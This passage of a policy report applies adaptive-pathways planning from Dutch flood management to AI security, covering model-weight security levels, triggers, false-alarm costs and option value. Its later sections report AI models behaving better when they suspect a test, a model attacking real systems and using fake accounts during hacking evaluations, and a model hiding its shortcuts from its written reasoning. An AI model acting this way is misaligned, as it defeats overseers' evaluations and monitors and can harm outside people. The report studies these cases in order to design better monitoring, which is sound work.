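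The use of tipping points in planning began in the Netherlands, where new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced officials to change regulations and update plans that relied on the old ones. According to Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, planners wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. So they first estimated how much change a measure could cope with, then used scenarios to estimate when that much change would come. If a dike works until the sea has risen by one meter, a new climate forecast changes the year in which the sea is likely to reach that level, but not the one-meter limit.

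The same reasoning works for AI, here with invented figures for the defenses. Suppose a developer's current defenses hold until attackers are eight times as capable as they are today, which is three doublings, and the next measure takes 18 months to install. The latest safe start is then:

latest start = time until the tipping point − lead time

If attackers' capability doubles every eight months, the tipping point is 24 months away and the developer can wait six months before starting. If it doubles every four months, as the UK government now estimates, the tipping point is 12 months away and the developer should have started six months ago.

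The new forecast doesn't change the condition, the next measure or the order of the steps, but it can make the schedule impossible to meet. The developer then needs a stopgap, such as letting fewer people use the model until the new defenses are ready. A pathway for AI should therefore include at least one measure that takes only days or weeks to put in place. The condition is also much vaguer than for a dike, because nobody measures attackers' skill as reliably as sea level.

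### How to build a map

Marchau and colleagues show how to build a map, using the example of an imaginary river, the Waas, based on Dutch data. In dry periods, the river gets too low for cargo ships.

1. Planners choose an objective and a number that shows when they have missed it. On the Waas, low water should stop ships for less than 2% of the year, or about seven days. The historical average is 29 days.
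2. They find out when the current policy fails. The analysts ran a model from 2000 to 2100 through 30 futures, made from three climate scenarios with ten weather sequences each. The current policy missed the target almost immediately.
3. They list possible measures and find the tipping point of each. A switch to medium-sized ships fails by 2004. Light dredging of the riverbed lasts the whole century with little or no climate change, but only until about 2082 in the severe scenario. Small ships and heavy dredging last the century in every scenario.
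4. They draw each measure as a line that ends at its tipping point, and connect it to the measures that would still work from there. The result looks like a metro map on which nobody can travel backward.
5. They compare the routes by cost and side effects, pick a first step, and list what they must do now to keep the later steps available.

A dead end is a line that stops without connecting to another measure. Medium-sized ships are nearly a dead end as a first step, because a new fleet costs about €40 million and misses the target almost at once. But the same ships combined with light dredging meet the target until 2100, even in the severe scenario. Planners who simply ranked the measures from best to worst would miss that a measure can work badly as a first step but well as a second.

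Transfer costs are what planners pay to move from one measure to the next, for example to remove or modify what they built earlier. Counting these costs can make some routes much less attractive, depending on when the tipping point comes and how heavily planners discount future spending.

The map also shows lock-in. Buying small ships or dredging heavily at the start would meet the target all century, but it would commit the region to a drastic measure before anyone knows whether it is necessary. The analysts preferred to start with light dredging, which costs only €15,000 to €20,000 a year and leaves the other options open. The value of this flexibility has to be calculated separately.

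### A map for protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a ready-made list of measures for protecting model weights. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has everything that SL1 to SL3 require. The definitions imply a tipping point for each level, although RAND did not present the levels as a pathway. The table's last column is a judgment about how each level affects later choices.

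| Level | Should stop | No longer enough when | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Professional hackers try their luck | Stays open |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | An insider or a major criminal group goes after the weights | Stays open, and every higher level needs it |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A leading state's hackers make a routine attempt | Stays open, but a poor choice of site can close SL5 |
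| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading states | A top state makes the theft a priority | Start early |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | RAND defines no higher level | Start years early; closes some ways of working |

A developer can reach a tipping point because attackers improve or because its models become more valuable. A criminal group with good AI tools may start to operate like a weak intelligence agency. A model that can automate AI research might attract a state that had ignored earlier models. The developer may therefore need different security levels for different models at the same time.

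Most of the work at the lower levels is useful on every route. At SL2 a developer keeps all copies of the weights in a few monitored places, which RAND calls a prerequisite for many other controls. At SL3 it lets employees use the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult. SL4 adds confidential computing, which protects the weights while the chips are using them, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the developer is serving a model to users.

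Most of the public work on the higher levels is recent. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3 (*Security*, 2025). The task force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The agenda for a July workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, lists talks on that draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST also released its own draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

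The feasibility of SL5 has changed too. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible," but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that developers could build today with proven technologies. Pathway planners call this an opportunity tipping point, the moment when a measure becomes feasible or attractive. The design covers only inference (running a finished model), so it does not show that a developer could train models or do research at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues still list open problems, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

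The draft standard covers only measures with long lead times, which developers must start early because they cannot add them quickly once the need is urgent. The building needs a continuous shell and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and preferably should have no windows. Chip makers have to build some security features into a chip's design before sending it to the factory, so a developer must tell them its requirements years ahead. Vetting and monitoring staff also requires a program that few private companies have. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

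Some steps rule out others. The SL5 draft requires each enclave that holds weights to fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model across distant data centers. A developer that trains across several linked sites therefore cannot adopt SL5 until it redesigns its training, and one that adopts SL5 early gives up the option of linking sites this way.

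A developer at SL2 may or may not need SL5 in three years. The cheapest start is to harden an ordinary data center to SL3 and perhaps SL4. This route probably can't reach SL5, because the building lacks the shielding and the chips lack the features that SL5 requires. Moving to SL5 would then require a second site and a wait of two years or more.

The developer could instead install the same SL3 controls in a building designed for SL5, order suitable chips and start vetting staff. It would pay more now, but it could upgrade to SL5 in six months if the task force's goal is realistic, which nobody has yet shown. At that speed, and with the five months of warning that the Mythos announcement gave, the developer would be exposed for one month instead of 19.

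The developer could also build a small SL5 site just for running its most dangerous model. This is likely to be quicker and cheaper than converting everything, but it wouldn't protect the model during training, and a thief could still steal any copy kept somewhere less secure.

For a developer that considers SL5 at all likely, the prepared building looks best. Marchau and colleagues recommend adaptive approaches when planners can implement a measure quickly relative to the pace of change. A new SL5 site takes far too long to meet that condition. Preparing the slow parts in advance shortens the remaining work enough for a trigger to be useful.

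The map covers only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. If an attacker could use stolen techniques to build a comparable model, even a perfect SL5 site would protect much less than it seems to.

### Objections to pathways

Critics worry that pathways favor small steps over transformation. A pathways map starts from today's measures, and the cheap, flexible first step usually looks attractive. Haasnoot and colleagues themselves write that climate adaptation is often too incremental and too slow. Working through security levels in order has the same bias. RAND generally advises developers to complete one level before investing in the next, which could leave a developer at SL3 with no time to reach SL5. But it advises developers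 that need several levels within a few years to start the slow measures in parallel.

Haasnoot and colleagues propose combining pathways with backcasting, in which planners describe the future they want and work backward to the steps it requires. The SL5 draft does roughly this. Planners could also add more radical options to the map, such as delaying a model they cannot protect or moving the weights to a government site. The think tank IFP recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility. Such additions largely answer the objection if planners make them before the first contract is signed.

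Disagreement about goals is harder to deal with. A tipping point is defined relative to an objective, so people with different goals will put it in different places. A developer might accept a small chance of theft that its government would consider intolerable. RAND's experts broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

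Relative tipping points are one way around this. People can agree that SL4 can stop stronger attackers than SL3 without agreeing on how strong an attacker SL3 can stop. Planners can also draw a separate map for each objective and look for a shared first step. The developer and its government might both want SL3 controls and a site design this year, even if they disagree about when to build. This postpones the dispute but doesn't resolve it, because someone will eventually have to pay for construction based on one side's threshold.

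Maps can also become unmanageable when many actors are involved. Five developers, each at one of five levels, give 3,125 combinations before counting chip makers, landlords and governments. The developers' choices also affect each other. If one developer builds an SL5 site but a rival with a similar model stays at SL2, an attacker can steal from the rival, so the SL5 site does much less to keep that capability out of the attacker's hands.

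Haasnoot and colleagues suggest interactive and multilevel pathways, which in practice could mean a separate map for each actor, with links where one actor's step depends on another's. A developer's map for protecting model weights might have only two such links: the chip maker's design deadline and any change in the law on vetting staff. One developer can manage that, but the approach works less well for a government that wants to protect a whole industry, because competitors may hide their plans or change them in response to each other. A government would probably do better to set a minimum level of protection for every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model and let each decide how to reach it.

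## Signposts and triggers

A pathway is useful only if its owner notices in time that the next step is due. A developer with a site prepared for SL5 will eventually have to decide whether to finish it, probably on evidence that is noisy, late or both. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) points out that planners rarely check whether their monitoring is good enough before they adopt a plan that depends on it.

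### Signpost, signal, trigger, threshold

The trigger, which starts the next measure, has to come well before the threshold, which is another name for the adaptation tipping point. A signal comes earlier still and starts only preparations, such as getting quotes from builders. The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan against floods and water shortages, had such a signal when evidence of faster sea-level rise appeared. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) reports that the programme ordered more research but did not change its schedule of measures.

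Coastal flooding in New Zealand shows how the terms fit together. Suppose a town's threshold is five floods in ten years of a size that now has a 1% chance each year. It can live with one such flood, but not five. Waiting to count all five would be too late, so the town counts smaller floods, which become frequent sooner as the sea rises. Its trigger could be five floods in ten years of a size that now has a 5% chance each year, and its signal could be five in ten years of a size that now has an 18% chance.

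At six New Zealand tide gauges, even this careful design gives planners only about 50% confidence that the trigger would come before the threshold, compared with about 80% for the signal. A trigger that is easier to reach would be safer, but the town might then act decades too early. The figures also vary by location. In places such as Zanzibar, where tides matter more than storms, the signal, trigger and threshold come so close together that there is little time to act between them.

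An AI program could count minor incidents in the same way, such as cases where a model reached a system it should not have but did no damage. This works on the coast because the rising sea makes both small and large floods more frequent. It is less clear that minor and serious AI incidents share a cause, so a count of minor ones is a better trigger for preparing to build safeguards than for building them.

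AI developers often use "threshold" for the capability level at which they promise new safeguards. In this report's terms, that level is a trigger. If this confusion leads a developer to set its trigger at the point of unacceptable harm, the safeguards will be late by the full time it takes to put them in place.

### The condition for acting on time

A warning time as long as the lead time is not quite enough in practice. Two delays come before the work starts, because somebody has to notice that the signpost has reached the trigger and somebody has to approve the spending. A plan is therefore on time only if

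warning time ≥ lead time + detection delay + decision delay

Suppose the Mythos announcement, five months before attacks rose, had met a developer's trigger for adding a misuse filter. If the filter took three months to put in place, the developer would have had two months to notice the trigger and decide to act. With a board that meets once a quarter, the wait for the next meeting alone could be longer than that.

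The decision delay is the easiest to shorten, since a board can approve money in advance, to be released if the trigger is reached. The detection delay is harder to shorten because it comes partly from the data. Averaging over a long period smooths out noise but delays the detection of change. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) show this in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, using records from the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagined that in 1985 the city had adopted an adaptive plan to raise its levees if floods above 2,000 cubic meters per second became more frequent than once in 25 years.

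The first signpost they tested was the yearly peak flow averaged over 15 years, which began to climb in 1997 but passed the highest of its possible trigger values only in 2012. The second was the largest flow in the past 25 years, which stayed below all its trigger values until 2010 and also provided strong evidence in 2012. A city that insisted on strong evidence would have waited 15 years after the first sign of change.

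Averages like these react too slowly for AI programs. A 12-month average lags a steady trend by about six months, so if attackers' capability doubles every four months, they would be nearly three times as capable as the average indicates.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm starts a measure that nobody needs yet, and a missed alarm leaves planners waiting when they should have acted. Raso and colleagues define the two probabilities like this:

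P(false alarm) = P(signpost ≥ trigger, given that conditions have not changed)

P(missed alarm) = P(signpost < trigger, given that the tipping point has come)

Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed alarm a Type II error. One sentence in the paper lists them in reverse order, but the paper's equations and graphs follow the standard usage.

Raising the trigger makes false alarms rarer and missed alarms more common. Suppose the developer in the facility example has finished stage one and is waiting for a reason to start the $50 million construction. Its signpost is the average score of the best models on a hacking test. The true score is 20 today and will be 50 at the tipping point, but readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. A correct alarm gives a year's warning, enough to finish construction. A false alarm wastes $50 million, and a missed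 one costs $120 million in damage during 12 months of late construction. The last column shows the sum of these two costs, each multiplied by its probability. All the figures are invented.

| Trigger | False alarm | Missed alarm | Cost of errors, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 30 | 16% | 2% | 10.7 |
| 32 | 12% | 4% | 10.1 |
| 35 | 7% | 7% | 11.4 |
| 40 | 2% | 16% | 20.2 |

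The cost of errors is lowest when the trigger is set near 32. A trigger far below today's score would always start construction, and errors would cost $50 million. A trigger that no model could reach would never start it, and errors would cost $120 million. Raso and colleagues value the monitoring by subtracting the lowest cost from the cost of always acting, which here gives a saving of about $40 million.

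A noisier signpost saves much less money. If the standard deviation is 30 instead of 10, the cheapest trigger falls to about 9, well below today's score, and the alarm would go off about 65% of the time even if nothing had changed. The errors would cost about $42.5 million, only $7.5 million less than building without any signpost, and running the tests could easily use up that saving.

The paper's main advice is therefore that planners should first look for a better signpost if no trigger value keeps both kinds of error low. If they cannot find one, they may do better with a static robust measure, which they build now instead of waiting for a trigger.

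The sum in the last column gives the two errors equal weight, which assumes that change and no change are equally likely. Planners would set the trigger higher if they thought the tipping point was a remote possibility and lower if they thought it was almost here, so the trigger still depends on the disputed probabilities. Raso and colleagues recommend drawing the curves separately for each group with a stake in the outcome. They regard the choice of signpost as mostly technical but the choice of trigger as partly political, because it shifts burdens from some people to others.

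Planners also need less certainty for cheap steps than for expensive ones. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by statistical significance. A trend is a strong signal if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time, a moderate signal at 5% to 15%, and a weak signal at up to 25%. A developer might ask for quotes on a weak signal but wait for a strong one before it starts construction. But Haasnoot and colleagues say that planners may have to act on a weak signal if the measure takes decades and being late would be disastrous.

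### The Afsluitdijk test

Raso and colleagues tried their method on the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometer dam that separates the Wadden Sea from a large lake in the Netherlands. Dutch standards allow it to fail no more than once in 10,000 years. The adaptive plan they studied starts with a renovation and leaves the next choice until about 2050. If the chance of failure has risen to 1 in 5,000 a year by then, engineers raise the dam. If it has fallen to 1 in 12,000, they can remove part of the outer core and build a more natural shore. The chance of failure could rise if the sea rises faster or storms get stronger.

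The first signpost was the average rate of sea-level rise at a nearby gauge over ten years. In the model, it detected a faster rise with very little error. But when stronger storms brought the dam to its tipping point and made it twice as likely to fail, the readings looked almost the same as today's, so anyone watching only this signpost would have missed the danger.

The second signpost was the highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years. Higher seas and stronger storms both raise this average, so it detected both kinds of change. Both error rates were low over a range of trigger values. Raising the dam unnecessarily would cost €380 million, while missing the need to raise it would add €320 million in flood risk. The cheapest trigger was between 2.3 and 2.6 meters, depending on which kind of change had occurred.

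The same signpost could not reliably detect a fall in risk to 1 in 12,000, because that is too close to the present level. Adding data from four neighboring gauges helped, but a noticeable chance of error remained. The real improvement would probably be smaller than calculated, because Raso and colleagues treated the gauges as independent, when a storm that hits one usually hits the others too.

The trigger was tested only in a model, and nobody will know for decades whether it works on the real dam. For AI programs, the most useful result is probably that the first signpost failed. It was precise and measured something that mattered, but it could not detect half of the danger.

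### How much warning the facility needs

The facility example can show how much warning makes waiting worthwhile. Let *w* be the months of warning left after the developer has noticed the trigger and approved the spending, up to 12. As before, the staged plan costs $10 million now for stage one and $50 million later for construction, which takes 12 months. Assume for now that the trigger never fails.

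- If the attacker never comes, the plan costs $10 million and its regret is 10.
- If the attacker comes at month 12, warning makes no difference, because stage one is not finished until then. The regret is 0.
- If the attacker comes at month 30, construction starts *w* months earlier and the exposure shrinks to 12 − *w* months. The plan costs 180 − 10*w*, compared with 60 for building at once, so the regret is 120 − 10*w*.

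largest regret of the staged plan = the larger of 10 and 120 − 10*w*

Building at once has a largest regret of 60, so staging is better only if *w* is more than six months. With the five months that the Mythos announcement gave, the staged plan's largest regret would be 70, or 90 if the developer took two of those months to decide.

The developer could reduce the warning it needs, rather than hope for more, by pairing a mediocre signpost with a modest interim defense. An earlier version of the staged plan spent another $10 million on hardening the existing site, which halved the monthly damage. That version's largest regret is the larger of 20 and 70 − 5*w*, so it beats building at once if the warning exceeds two months. With five months of warning, its largest regret is 45.

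Warning helps a developer much less if it has prepared nothing. With no design and no site, it needs 24 months from the trigger to be ready. Even with 12 months' warning, it would be exposed for a year if the attacker came at month 30, and its largest regret would still be 120.

Triggers can fail. A false alarm in the future without an attacker raises the staged plan's cost to $60 million, which is no worse than building at once. A missed alarm before an attack at month 30 brings the plan's largest regret back to 120. The minimax regret rule doesn't account for how likely an outcome is, so a developer that follows it strictly and thinks a missed alarm is possible at all should build at once. That seems too strict for a trigger that fails one time in a hundred. A planner willing to use probabilities can calculate the staged plan's expected value instead.

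### Hacking tests as signposts

The first thing to check about an AI signpost is whether it measures what matters and whether anyone can measure it well. Raso and colleagues call these properties relevance and observability, and multiply them to get a signpost's informativeness. They divide observability into accuracy (freedom from systematic error) and precision (freedom from random scatter). More relevant signposts are often less observable. For example, a once-in-a-century flood is highly relevant to a city's safety but nearly impossible to track.

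Tests of hacking skill are fairly good signposts because they measure the cause of the threat rather than its effects, and such measures usually change earlier and with less noise. When these tests are wrong, they mostly underestimate a model's skill, since a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or a longer run. A model that breaks into a realistic network has the skill to do so, although the lack of live defenders can make the test too easy. Planners should therefore give more weight to a success than to a failure.

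These tests stop measuring progress once the best models solve every task, as they did with AISI's Zero Energy network on its first use. The score cannot rise any further, so the signpost no longer shows whether a jump in capability is large or small. A planner needs a test that current models mostly fail, with the trigger somewhere in the middle of the scale.

Test results can also stop arriving. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk hacking tests, tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, and that it was ready to resume most testing around October 1. The pause was sensible, but it covered September, when, according to the NCSC, the rise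 in AI-assisted attacks began. A plan that relied on these results would have had no new ones as attacks increased. It should include a substitute signpost, or specify what its owner will do if results stop for more than a month.

### When models suspect a test

Behavioral tests, which measure whether a model cheats or oversteps its instructions, have a more serious problem because a model may behave better when it is being tested. Recent models increasingly recognize when they are in a test, and this seems to change what some of them do.

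peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that one new Anthropic model cheated much less often when told that it was in a test, while its predecessor hardly changed. This was a forum post about a few days' work, and the writer calls the results very tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at the company's own audit of a sister model. The auditors found test awareness behind a choice or action in a larger share of transcripts than for earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

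Experts can disagree about the same results. Anthropic and AISI both examined a July incident that AISI reported in August, and both found that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was the most aggressive of those they tested. They disagree on why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It would be good news if better training explained the improvement, but if the newer models had noticed the test, their scores would be poor evidence of how they behave in real use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

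Holding back is worse for a trigger than noise, because it pushes every reading in the same direction. Suppose models in the invented hacking test above held back and scored 15 points too low. With the trigger at 32, the chance of a missed alarm would rise from 4% to 38%. More readings would not help, since they would all be too low. False alarms would almost disappear, so the developer might even conclude that its monitoring had become more reliable. It could correct for the low scores by lowering the trigger by 15 points, but only if it knew the size of the effect, which may differ for each new model.

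Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give evidence against excusing bad results because the model thought the situation was simulated. In their replications of the AISI incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing this, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Planners can apply this by counting each bad result in full toward the trigger and not letting a later good result cancel it.

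### Signposts that training can spoil

Developers also watch a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before acting. This text is a useful signpost because a plan to cheat may appear there before the model cheats. It can become less useful if training rewards the model for reasoning that shows no such plans.

Google described such a case in October 2026. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. A planner who watched only the reasoning would have recorded an improvement. Google's account is good evidence that the problem can occur in a real training run. The company caught it by checking behavior separately, which is a reason to keep a second signpost that training does not affect.

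*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of this in May. A program that plans to rely on monitoring for three years should therefore track how well its monitors work as a separate signpost, for example by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

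Signposts can also fail because people work around them. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) describes a water company that required central approval for equipment replacements above a certain price. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the limit. AI developers would be similarly tempted if passing a trigger obliged them to delay a profitable model. They could test the model with weaker tools, or release several small upgrades that each stay below the trigger. An outside tester with no stake in the release makes this harder.

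### Incident counts

Incidents are more convincing than test scores because they are closer to the harm a program is meant to prevent. Haasnoot and colleagues make the same point about flood damage, but add that such signposts tend to respond later and reflect many causes. The Japanese breach reports of October 2026 have both weaknesses.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found the set in August while preparing material for METR.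 It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

The count therefore rose by a third without any new incident, and the fourth incident was detected about seven months after it happened, which is longer than the whole warning period from the Mythos announcement. The wider search makes the final count much more trustworthy, but not directly comparable with last year's, when no one searched on that scale. A program that wants to use incidents as a trigger should fix the search effort in advance and report incidents per million transcripts searched, along with the dates each incident occurred and was discovered.

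### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. This would in effect make perplexity a signpost with triggers for the whole industry. Perplexity is very easy to observe. It falls smoothly from one model to the next, requires no judges, and never reaches a maximum score as a hacking test does. Developers can also calculate it soon after the first stage of training, months before attackers could use the finished model.

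Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December with his company's own figures and an offer to work together, but he doubted that perplexity was the right measure. He pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, and argued that developers could easily game it and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Capability could then keep rising without any change in the signpost, much as stronger storms could endanger the Afsluitdijk even if the rate of sea-level rise stayed the same.

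Kaplan's objection is a strong argument against using perplexity alone as a trigger. METR's observation that broader indices of capability do not show the same sudden acceleration also suggests that perplexity and practical skill do not always improve together. But Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, and perplexity can still be useful. A sudden fall in perplexity would be a reasonable signal to bring forward capability tests, because a false alarm would take up a few weeks of testers' time, but it would be a poor reason to start a $50 million building.

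Tying each signpost to the action it triggers also helps planners decide how many they need. Raso and colleagues advise covering every important uncertainty with as few signposts as possible. Planners don't need to know which cause is at work if the response is the same. If a city will raise its levees whether heavier rain or new construction upstream is swelling the river, it can just monitor the river. Similarly, if a developer will finish its secure site whether criminals or a foreign state try to steal the model weights, it can watch for any serious intrusion attempt. Several signposts that depend on the same thing add little except false confidence. For example, if a model can recognize three behavioral tests equally well, passing all three does not give three independent confirmations that it is safe.

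Long plans also need signposts that stay comparable from year to year, and Hermans and colleagues warn that frequent changes to a monitoring system make the people who supply the data tired and cynical. An AI program still has little choice but to change its tests, because they go out of date within months. When it replaces a test, it can run both the old and new ones on the same few models to work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old trigger. It should do this before the best models solve everything on the old test, because after that the two scales no longer overlap usefully.

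## Option value

A developer with a half-prepared secure site keeps paying for the land, the design and the tests it uses to decide when to build. In return it gets option value, the value of being able to decide later with more information. Economists and engineers use the term differently and can put different figures on the same project.

### Waiting, learning and design

Economists who study investment usually use "option value" to mean the value of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can postpone a project holds something like a stock option, because it has the right to invest but no obligation to. Investing uses up that right, so the project has to earn back its cost plus the value of the right. A project that looks profitable today may therefore still be worth postponing. Economists call such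 rights real options because they concern physical assets instead of shares.

Quasi-option value is a narrower idea. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result independently that year. They had in mind choices such as whether to develop a wild valley, which nobody can restore if it later turns out to have been worth more intact. Quasi-option value counts only the benefit of learning:

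quasi-option value = expected value of waiting and learning − expected value of waiting without learning

A cybersecurity example shows the difference. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restates a case that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn first published in 2003. A company can hire a security consultancy for the rest of the year for a nonrefundable $1 million. The prevented breaches will save the company either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month it will know which. The fee is the same if the company hires a month late. The middle row of the table follows from these figures.

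| Choice | Expected net saving |
|---|---|
| Hire now | $440,000 |
| Wait a month, learn nothing, then hire | $320,000 |
| Wait a month, then hire only if savings are high | $600,000 |

The value of waiting is $160,000, the difference between the last row and the first. The quasi-option value is $280,000 because it leaves out the $120,000 in savings the company can expect to lose in the first month. An adviser who quotes only the quasi-option value makes delay look better than it is.

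Engineers can also create options by changing a design, for example by giving a dam foundations that could carry a higher wall. The building prepared for SL5 is an option of this kind. Engineering Options Analysis, which Richard de Neufville of MIT helped develop, is a method for valuing such options. Analysts simulate each design through many futures and compare the full range of results, including the worst ones. Unlike analysts who use financial methods, they don't need to find a single fair price for the option. *Engineering Options Analysis (EOA)* (de Neufville, Smet and colleagues, 2019) stresses that these designs need monitoring plans, so that managers know when to use the option.

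### When an option is worth having

An option has value only if the future is uncertain, the planner will learn something useful before the later decision, and the earlier choice is hard to reverse. Gordon and colleagues note that a company that could recover its whole investment by selling the assets would have no reason to delay an attractive project. A misuse filter is almost as easy to reverse, so a developer gains almost nothing by waiting to see whether it needs one.

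Learning is the condition planners most easily take for granted. The information has to arrive in time and be able to change the decision. A developer that must build a secure site anyway, for example because of a government contract, gains nothing by waiting for another year of threat reports. Some uncertainty also doesn't shrink with time. If no one ever finds out whether a leading state can break into an SL4 site, a developer that waits three years for the answer loses three years of protection and still doesn't have it.

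Planners can sometimes learn without waiting. In a second version of the example, the company joins a group whose members share details of their breaches, which lets it predict its savings with 85% accuracy. It hires at once if the predicted savings are high and waits a month if they are low. This is worth $646,000 on average, compared with $600,000 from always waiting, and it beats always waiting as long as the prediction is more than 72% accurate. Better information therefore tends to bring security spending forward. This is an argument for AI funders to pay for shared incident data and independent tests, even if these never prevent an attack directly.

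### Delay can be irreversible too

In the valley example, doing nothing keeps the choice open. In security, doing nothing can close it, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

Companies tend to wait for a breach before spending more on security. After its large data breach in 2013, the retailer Target told investors that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies with major breaches and found that they immediately and significantly increased security spending afterward. Breaches often hurt earnings for a year but usually made little long-term difference to measures such as share price, so waiting may have been a reasonable choice for these companies.

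It is a much worse guide to protecting model weights. A retailer can reissue stolen payment cards, but reissuing a model does not make the stolen copy useless. Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders, and the executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little, if any, thought to the costs that a breach imposes on them. A developer that calculates option value from its own losses alone will wait longer than the public would want.

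*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) treats the theft of model weights as the loss of an option. A developer that finds an unreleased model is dangerous can delay its release until safeguards are ready, but nobody can make that choice once a foreign government has the weights.

### The facility example with probabilities

A planner can use probabilities to work out when staging costs less on average than building at once. Let *p*₁ be the probability that no attacker comes and *p*₃ the probability that one comes at month 30. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate and *m* the missed-alarm rate, and suppose a working alarm gives 12 months of usable warning.

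- If no attacker comes, staging saves the $50 million construction cost, unless a false alarm starts construction anyway. The average saving is 50(1 − *a*).
- If the attacker comes at month 12, both plans cost $180 million.
- If the attacker comes at month 30, both plans cost $60 million when the alarm works. When it fails, staging costs $120 million more.

Staging is therefore cheaper on average when

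50 *p*₁ (1 − *a*) > 120 *m* *p*₃

Suppose *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₃ is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2. Staging gains $11 million if the alarm misses 25% of attacks, and loses $1.6 million if it misses 60%. The two plans break even when the alarm misses about 56% of attacks.

The developer's experts would dispute those probabilities, so the table repeats the calculation for three of the experts. Each expert gives a 20% chance of an attack at month 12, and the false-alarm rate is still 0.2. Gains are in millions of dollars.

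| Expert | No attacker | Month 30 | Gain if *m* = 0.25 | Gain if *m* = 0.6 | Staging wins if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 70% | 10% | 25.0 | 20.8 | Any value |
| Undecided | 50% | 30% | 11.0 | −1.6 | 56% |
| Worried | 20% | 60% | −10.0 | −35.2 | 11% |

With the better alarm, the skeptical and undecided experts both favor staging. The worried expert would favor it only if the alarm missed fewer than one attack in nine. The developer can therefore address the disagreement by measuring and improving its alarm, which is easier than determining what attackers will do in 2029.

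The undecided expert's $11 million is also the most the developer should pay for the monitoring. Without an alarm, the developer would do better to build at once, so the alarm is worth only what staging saves compared with building immediately.

These gains depend on a full year of warning. With the better alarm but only the five months of warning that the Mythos announcement gave, the undecided expert's $11 million gain becomes a loss of about $4.8 million. Staging needs a little over seven months of warning to break even. Hardening the existing site for $10 million also helps here. If the developer adds it to both plans, the staged plan costs $74.4 million on average with five months of warning, compared with $82 million for building at once.

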